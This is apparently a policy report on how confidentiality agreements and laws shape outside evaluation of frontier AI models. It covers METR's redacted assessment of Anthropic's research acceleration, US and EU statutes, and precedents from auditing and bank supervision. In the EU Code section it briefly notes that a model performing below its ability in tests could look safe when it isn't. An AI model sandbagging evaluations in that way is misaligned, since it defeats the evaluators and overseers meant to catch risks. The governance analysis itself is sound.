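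Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share something outside the agreed scope or use a channel that the company hasn't secured. A company can also use a vague policy against people whose disclosures it finds inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to choose between these explanations, and companies rarely release either in an employment dispute.

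The dismissals may affect evaluators either way. An evaluator inside a company learns a lot from employees who volunteer things it didn't know to ask about. An OpenAI employee who has doubts about a monitoring system now has a reason to check with a manager before raising them with METR, or to say nothing. This is a guess about incentives, and it would be hard to find evidence of conversations that never took place. The dispute did not end METR's access, since OpenAI announced its agreement with METR and three other evaluators five weeks later. Such an agreement protects the evaluator's access, but an employee who talks to the evaluator has to rely on company policies and whistleblower law.

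### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help it build better models could advance much faster than outsiders expect. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked on the assessment until 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

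Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The table compares METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them, with Anthropic's estimates from August.

| Source | What it measures | Multiple of the earlier or unaided rate |
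|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | Effect of AI on research speed | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private risk report | Effect of AI on research speed | Just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative benchmark analyses | The same growth under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
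| METR's analysis with all developers' models | Growth in scores | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's public wording in August reached a wide audience, including investors, through stories such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

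The public statement was accurate, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate ran high gave it some reason to put the figure below two. But a reader who saw only "not yet" could have imagined 1.3 as easily as 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The public learned this nearly twelve weeks after Benzinga's story, and might never have learned it if Anthropic had not shown METR the private report under a promise of confidentiality.

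#### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right over non-public information to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was free to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

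Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. That analysis may matter more than the current rate of progress for judging what 2027 will look like.

The remaining evidence supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR was able to include the scores of unreleased models, which make that argument very hard to defend. Even with those scores, METR's benchmark analyses give estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace. METR's judgement that the pace has roughly doubled also rests on evidence that the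 public can't see, and Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. But if the evidence had been published, other researchers could have argued for a different interpretation. As it is, the headline number tends to be reported without its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks.

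#### The British committee's request

Liam Byrne, the British committee chair, first asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

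Byrne (2026) made the confidential request the same day and set a deadline of 11 December. Byrne argued that the reasons for not publishing commercially sensitive material did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee. In the US, Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be a legal order rather than a request.

#### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports

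Readers lost much less to confidentiality in METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and METR found the redactions justified on balance. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assurances.

In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. It objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release supported it. It published its original review alongside a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make,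 so that readers could compare the two.

An evaluator bound to secrecy can therefore still embarrass the company it reviews. The November assessment was probably harder to publish because it covered how fast the company was improving its models. Evidence of that overlaps with evidence of how a company improves them, which is what competitors most want to know.

### How far the cases generalise

Each of the four cases is known because a contractor, an evaluator that publishes its own compromises, or employees who had lost their jobs spoke up. The cases can't show how often confidentiality changes what evaluators publish, because they exclude both omissions that nobody mentioned and the many reports that lost nothing important. Jurkovic and colleagues, for instance, made only minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments.

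METR appears in three of the four cases, partly because it discloses more than most evaluators. An evaluator that made worse compromises but did not disclose them would appear in fewer.

The cases show that these problems occur even with respected evaluators and with companies that say they want scrutiny, but not that legislation would have prevented them. A statute might have given Anthropic the same power to protect trade secrets, and a law on testing unreleased models might not have covered Epoch's mathematics problems. The OpenAI dispute is the least informative of the four cases because its central facts are still contested.

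### Whether evidence about risk should be public

In September, six weeks before the Anthropic assessment appeared, Cotra argued for publishing as much of the evidence about risk as possible. Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views. Cotra accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read a report and form their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

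According to Cotra, much of the benefit of publication would go to the AI companies. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mostly from what each publishes. That material rarely contains enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it on its own models. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who might balance safety and speed differently because they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain far less than company employees from faster progress.

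Cotra also wants people to be able to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated carefully. A developer could then choose an overly friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions for intellectual property. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but omitted its prompts and code, and Cotra thought that a careful reader could still interpret the incident about as well as its investigators. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard, under terms that METR had accepted.

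Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic justified the November redactions more narrowly, saying they were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made a similar argument on X but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

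Safety concerns strengthen the argument about speeding up rivals. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and if a faster race is more dangerous, publishing methods for faster research would add to the danger. Byrne reads the same argument as a sign that companies put competition ahead of public safety. Safety and competition would both lead Anthropic to redact the same passages, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

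Cotra's case is most persuasive for evidence about safeguards, such as how often a monitor misses misbehaviour, because a rival that copies a better monitor makes its own models safer to use. The case is weaker for evidence about research speed, because the details that let outsiders check a finding may also let a competitor imitate the work. Sometimes the evidence can be published without those details. METR was able to use the benchmark scores of Anthropic's unreleased models in public, and these show how fast the models improved without revealing how Anthropic trained them.

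Byrne's proposal to read the report in confidence would avoid most of the commercial harm if the committee kept the secret. It would let a few more people check METR's reasoning, probably with help from technical advisers. But it would do little for the companies and outside scientists Cotra hopes to inform, because they would still have nothing to examine.

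## What AI laws in force give an outside evaluator

No AI law in force in the US or the EU gives a private evaluator the right to test an unreleased model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise evaluators access and time. Illinois has enacted a law requiring annual audits, but they don't begin until 2028. In September 2026, California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create an official status and a register for AI auditors.

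| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois act | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 | Audits from January 2028 | State must set them up by 2028 and 2029 |
| Access for the evaluator | None | None | None in the Act; the Code promises it | Materials needed for a compliance audit | None |
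| Minimum time | None | None | Code suggests 20 business days | None | None |
| Secrecy duty on the evaluator | None | None | Only on experts the Commission appoints | Developer may impose one | None |
| Publication or reporting | Developer discloses the extent of evaluators' involvement | Same as SB 53 | Code protects publication only for tests of released models | Developer must publish the audit report, with redactions | Auditor reports to the company it audits |
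| Overrides contrary contracts | For some of the developer's employees | No | Not through the Code, but EU whistleblower law does | For some of the developer's employees | For auditors' employees who report the auditor |

### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

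The law doesn't require outside testing, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. A developer that did use METR would not have to disclose how many days METR had for testing or whether METR could read the model's chain of thought. If the testing was part of the assessment that the developer's own framework requires, the developer might have to summarise METR's results, but it could do so in its own words.

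SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer announced that an evaluator had cleared its model when the evaluator had reported that it could not measure the risk. The law also makes it slightly easier to involve evaluators early. Giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share a checkpoint without first publishing the report required before deployment.

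*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The speed of change is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against making developers disclose how many days an evaluator had to test a model.

New York considered going further. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which the final act omits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Legislators removed both before passing the bill in June 2025. The governor then reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, SB 53. The resulting compromise adopted much of California's text but kept a 72-hour deadline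 for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The final text matches SB 53 on outside evaluators, because the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and could ask for more detailed reports, but it would probably struggle to restore by regulation an audit that legislators had removed.

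### The EU's code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and test them against attack, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted at the European Commission's request. Developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

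Signatories of the Code agree to have "independent external evaluators" assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they should have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and should allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

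Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. A small update to a well-tested model may not need a new outside evaluation, and few organisations can test for some of the more specialised risks. But the developer is the first to judge similarity, based partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A model that performs below its ability in tests, or whose abilities exceed what the tests can measure, could look similarly safe when it isn't. Outside evaluators would be most useful in those cases.

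Charnock and colleagues observe that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what that means in practice. The Code does give examples of what an evaluation team may need, depending on the risk and the type of test: the model's activations, its output probabilities, its chain of thought, or the version with the fewest safeguards. The team should also get relevant information about training data and earlier results. But a developer can argue that a given test doesn't call for white-box access, and the Code gives the evaluator no way to appeal.

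The Code is more definite about time, giving "at least 20 business days" as an indication of what most evaluations need. METR had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic has signed the Code. Anthropic may still have kept its commitment, because the figure is only indicative, another evaluator may have had longer, and one of the exceptions may have applied. An evaluator can use the 20 days in a negotiation, but this flexibility makes the figure hard to enforce.

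NDAs take priority over the Code's rules on reporting. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They attach any available reports from external evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an NDA lets the developer veto a report, the Code does not override that veto.

Evaluators of released models get much better terms. Signatories agree to give some of them free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The drafters could have extended similar protection to evaluators of unreleased models, with stronger rules on trade secrets. An early draft put more emphasis on testing before release and would have committed signatories to "sufficient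 independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*.

Under Article 92 of the act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, demand access through an API or to the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Its enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An expert appointed this way would have legal backing, but only for that evaluation.

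### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of SB 53 but also requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

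The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own safety framework. This differs from testing a model before release. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that specialists will test every new model for help with biological weapons. The auditor would check that the test took place and that the developer acted on the result, but wouldn't have to repeat the test and might arrive ten months after the launch. An annual audit is poorly suited to stopping a particular release, but it can reveal that a company routinely skips its own tests, which an evaluator with only one checkpoint wouldn't discover.

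Within that scope, the auditor has a right to access "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. A developer could not refuse to show the auditor the private version of a risk report, whereas Anthropic could have refused to show it to METR. Access to the model itself is less certain, because an auditor would have to show that checking compliance required it. The act sets no minimum time for the audit.

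The act leaves the NDA in place. The developer can impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, limit the auditor to reading documents on its premises, and restrict copying and note-taking, as long as the aim is to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The act sets no limit on how long the secrecy lasts and makes no exception for an auditor who finds an urgent danger and wants to warn the state.

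Its rules on publication are stronger. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot block publication. It may redact only what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed, which gives readers some idea of the access the auditor had.

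But the developer makes the redactions, and the act gives the auditor no right to publish anything or to dispute the redactions in public. METR's contract with Anthropic is better on this point because it lets METR publish its own analysis and comment on whether the redactions were justified. Under the act, even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report. The act does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

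Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the audit requirement. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The listed violations include failing to have the required audit, but not withholding documents from the auditor. To penalize withholding, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without proper access is not the audit the law requires. That argument seems sound, but an auditor denied access could not make it in court, because the act gives private parties no right to sue.

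### Official status without access in California

StateScoop described California's September laws as creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The two laws govern who may call themselves an auditor and how auditors must behave, but neither gives auditors access to anything.

Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". By 2028 it must publish criteria covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and procedures for suspending or removing a designation. The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Late amendments in August added this clause and removed a proposed state commission on AI standards. BSA, a trade association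 for software companies, welcomed the amendments but still considered the scheme premature.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that the system was audited to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive. This could create demand for audits without a mandate. It could also attract developers to undemanding auditors, so a lot depends on how strict the agency's criteria turn out to be.

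AB 1405 applies to audits of whether an AI system has the internal controls that state law requires. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must not check their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months. A test of what an unreleased model can do would probably fall outside this definition, so METR could continue most of its current work without registering.

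The law requires auditors to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had. Evaluators have often wanted to publish this information, but the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. Legislators removed that restriction, so confidentiality still depends on the contract.

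Virginia has ordered a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills, expects a Virginia licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### What an NDA cannot forbid

Several older laws protect some disclosures despite an NDA, mostly those made to the authorities. The most useful to evaluators is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016. It gives individuals immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also protects disclosures in court papers filed under seal. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, rival evaluators or the public.

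The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, and much of what worries evaluators doesn't break any law. For example, a developer does not generally break US law by releasing a model that turns out to be good at cyberattacks. SB 53 has made the immunity more useful by creating new violations to report. If an evaluator's results contradict a developer's public statements about catastrophic risk, the evaluator's staff may reasonably suspect that those statements are misleading and can take the evidence to California's attorney general.

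The immunity covers trade-secret claims, but a developer might still sue for breach of the NDA. The person would then have to argue that enforcing the contract would violate public policy. US courts often accept this argument for reports to the authorities, but are less likely to if the person took far more documents than the report needed. Securities law offers firmer protection in a narrower area. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. An evaluator who believed a developer was misleading investors about a model's safety could rely on this rule.

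SB 53 goes further for a small group of people. It bars developers from using any policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to involve a violation, which fills the main gap in the federal immunity. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

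Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must give the employee monthly updates on their response to a report and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter. The Illinois act has similar rules and adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient.

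A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility would have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which usually protect employees who report a violation but not those who report a danger that is legal.

### Protection for an evaluator's staff

Suppose a researcher from an outside evaluator is working inside a developer and finds that a safeguard the developer has publicly praised does not work. The researcher wants to tell the attorney general, but the NDA forbids it.

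Read literally, SB 53 might help the researcher. Its definition of a covered employee does not specify whose employee the person must be, the researcher is responsible for assessing risk, and the NDA is a contract that a developer made. But the rest of the whistleblower section concerns workplace notices, managers and internal reporting channels, which suggests that legislators had the developer's own staff in mind. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* also describes the law as applying to employees of frontier developers. A careful lawyer would advise the researcher not to rely on the literal reading until a court had accepted it.

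The federal immunity is a safer basis because it covers any individual. In *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), a federal court in Ohio applied it to an employee of an outside consulting firm who had given a utility's documents to a lawyer and the SEC. So the researcher could take evidence of a misleading statement to a lawyer and then, in confidence, to the attorney general. The evaluator as an organisation is in a weaker position because the statute refers to individuals. The immunity also wouldn't prevent the developer from ending the evaluator's access.

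AB 1405 will not change much for this researcher. It will bar registered auditors from punishing employees who report that the auditor has broken AB 1405's own rules, such as those on conflicts of interest. It has no similar protection for employees who report what they learn about the developer they are auditing.

EU law gives outside evaluators more protection. The Whistleblower Directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers as well as its own employees, and no agreement can waive that protection. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. A person can also go public in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. A researcher in Paris may therefore be able to disclose something that a colleague in the same job in San Francisco could not. The Paris researcher would still need to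 suspect a breach of EU law, and a worrying test result is not necessarily evidence of one.

### Protection for developers' staff who talk to evaluators

If an engineer tells an embedded evaluator that managers cut a safety test short to meet a launch date, SB 53 probably does not protect the conversation, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients. The law would protect the same engineer for telling the attorney general, provided they were a covered employee with reasonable grounds to believe there was a serious danger or a violation. Telling the evaluator is the more routine and less drastic step, and it might solve the problem without involving the state.

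The engineer could argue that an evaluator with authority to investigate is "another covered employee", but this depends on the same untested literal reading. The federal immunity covers disclosures that reach an official indirectly, so it might apply if the evaluator was passing evidence to a regulator. It would not cover an ordinary briefing. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows that an employee may risk losing their job, though the reasons for the dismissals are disputed.

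For now, employees' best protection is the developer's permission, because sharing information with the company's authorisation does not break a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's policy of encouraging staff to speak openly to METR may therefore protect them more than any statute, at least until Anthropic changes the policy or disagrees with someone about what it covers.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill with broader clauses that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law was broken, and would make any contract waiving these rights unenforceable. The bill might protect an individual evaluator who contracts directly with a developer, but salaried staff of an evaluation organization would have to argue that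 it covered them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that deployed a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Private evaluators would get access only if the department brought them into the programme. Neither bill appears to have become law, and the June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary submissions.

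## How statutory status has worked for auditors, bank examiners and sworn researchers

US statutes give company auditors, bank examiners and researchers who use confidential government data a legal status that lets them see information companies would rather keep private. British financial law does the same for the "skilled person", whom a firm often hires to report on it to the regulator. These laws are old enough to have a record of success and failure, unlike the new AI laws.

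### Company auditors in the US

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must publish accounts that an outside accounting firm has audited. Congress tightened the rules for these firms in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Many of the rules are in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*). The company pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

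An audit firm can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and its lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. The firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year. Accountants' wider independence rules also cover private life. Gyges argues that these rules would probably require METR staff who deal with Anthropic to step aside, because an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have a conflict. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

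US auditors get access mostly through leverage. Federal law gives them no general right to inspect a company's files, but a listed company needs an audit opinion, and the SEC doesn't accept one if the company restricted the auditor's work. Officers who mislead or coerce an auditor also break the law. An AI evaluator has no such leverage, because a developer can launch a model even if the evaluator withdraws.

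The auditor's duty of secrecy comes mainly from professional rules, state licensing and its contract with the client, but Section 10A overrides that duty for serious wrongdoing. An auditor that sees signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred and, if so, tell managers and the audit committee unless the act is clearly trivial. It must also report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not dealt with it, and that failure would probably lead the auditor to resign or depart from its standard opinion.

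The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within one more business day, even if it resigns. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit over the report's conclusions, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send it. The company can therefore report itself first, but it can't stop the auditor from reporting. The published terms for AI evaluators contain nothing similar.

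Sarbanes–Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms under the SEC's supervision. It inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years if they have fewer. The act originally allowed fines of up to $15 million for a firm's deliberate or reckless violations, and the board can bar a firm from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

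The PCAOB's inspection files are confidential, and its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The secrecy has failed at least once. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after getting stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The leak came from inside the PCAOB, whose staff had a statutory duty of secrecy.

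### Resident bank examiners

Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as the precedent for putting METR inside Anthropic. Under the national bank law, as reproduced by the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, appoints examiners and decides how often they visit. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and they must give the Comptroller a full and detailed report. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year. Banks fund their examiners even though they don't choose them. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 12, §481*, the examiners' pay comes from fees and assessments, which the law does not treat as government appropriations.

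A bank examiner who reveals borrowers' names without permission can go to prison for up to a year. The trade-secrets law that binds CAISI's staff also applies to federal examiners. Banking rules also forbid banks from disclosing the examiners' conclusions, so the public rarely sees an examination report.

A separate provision helps examiners see the legal advice a bank has received. A bank that gives its regulator a lawyer's confidential memo can still withhold the memo from everyone else. A company that shows such a memo to an ordinary outsider may lose the right to withhold it from others, which gives Anthropic a good reason to keep privileged material from METR. A contract between Anthropic and METR could not fully solve this problem, because it would not bind the people who might sue Anthropic.

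Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, considers the comparison with METR misleading. She told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). The evaluators Amodei proposed can only investigate and report. Hill thinks they look much like an internal compliance department if an AI company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

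Hill is right about power, but METR can publish its analysis and rely on its readers to act on it. A compliance department or a bank examiner can't publish, and examiners depend on the regulator to act on what they find.

Bank supervision also has a mixed record, as Hill acknowledges. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had access and legal authority and had seen many of the weaknesses, but they did not act quickly enough to make the bank fix them.

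How strictly examiners rate banks also depends on whom they work for. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied state-chartered banks that alternated between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, and reported in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state examiners did. The schedule largely rules out the explanation that federal examiners got worse banks. State regulators may have been more lenient because they worried about the local economy or had fewer resources.

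### Skilled persons in British finance

Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a financial regulator order an expert report on a firm it supervises. The regulator can hire the expert, known as a skilled person, or make the firm hire one the regulator has nominated or approved. The regulator sets the questions and the deadline, and the firm pays in either case. The skilled person is usually an accounting, law or consulting firm.

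Under the regulator's rules, the firm's contract with the skilled person must waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the skilled person from telling the regulator what they found. The contract must also require the skilled person to cooperate with the regulator and alert it to serious problems, and must let the regulator enforce these terms in court. A developer's NDA, by contrast, generally restricts what an evaluator can disclose.

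The firm and its contractors must give the skilled person reasonable help, and anyone who knowingly gives false information faces up to two years in prison. The regulator's staff, and experts it instructs, face the same maximum sentence if they disclose confidential information without authorisation. A skilled person hired by the firm is probably bound to secrecy mainly by contract.

The firm under review pays the skilled person and might hope for leniency, but the skilled person needs the regulator's approval for the next job. This gives them a reason to satisfy the regulator, and perhaps also to recommend more work for consultants.

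The public may still learn little of what a reviewer finds. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory finished its report in 2016 and found widespread inappropriate treatment, but the regulator published only a summary, citing its duty of confidentiality. The House of Commons Treasury Committee then demanded the full report from the regulator and published it in February 2018. Byrne's committee is in a weaker position with the METR assessment, because no British regulator is known to have an unredacted copy.

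### Researchers sworn to secrecy

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, protects information that people and companies give US statistical agencies under a promise of confidentiality. An agency can make an outside researcher its "agent" through a written agreement. The researcher promises to obey the same secrecy law as the agency's staff and works under its supervision, often in a secure data centre. The agency decides whether to approve the project and checks the results before releasing them. The researcher's university or grant usually covers the cost.

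Knowingly disclosing protected information to someone not entitled to it is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Bank examiners face a much lighter penalty. There appear to be no publicly reported prosecutions of outside researchers under the act, which may mean the controls work, agencies deal with breaches quietly, or both.

The access has produced a lot of research. Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero used the gradual opening of US Census research data centres to compare economists with and without a centre nearby. Those near a centre published more in leading journals, and policy documents cited their work more often. The centres rely mainly on the Census Bureau's own secrecy law, which has similar penalties.

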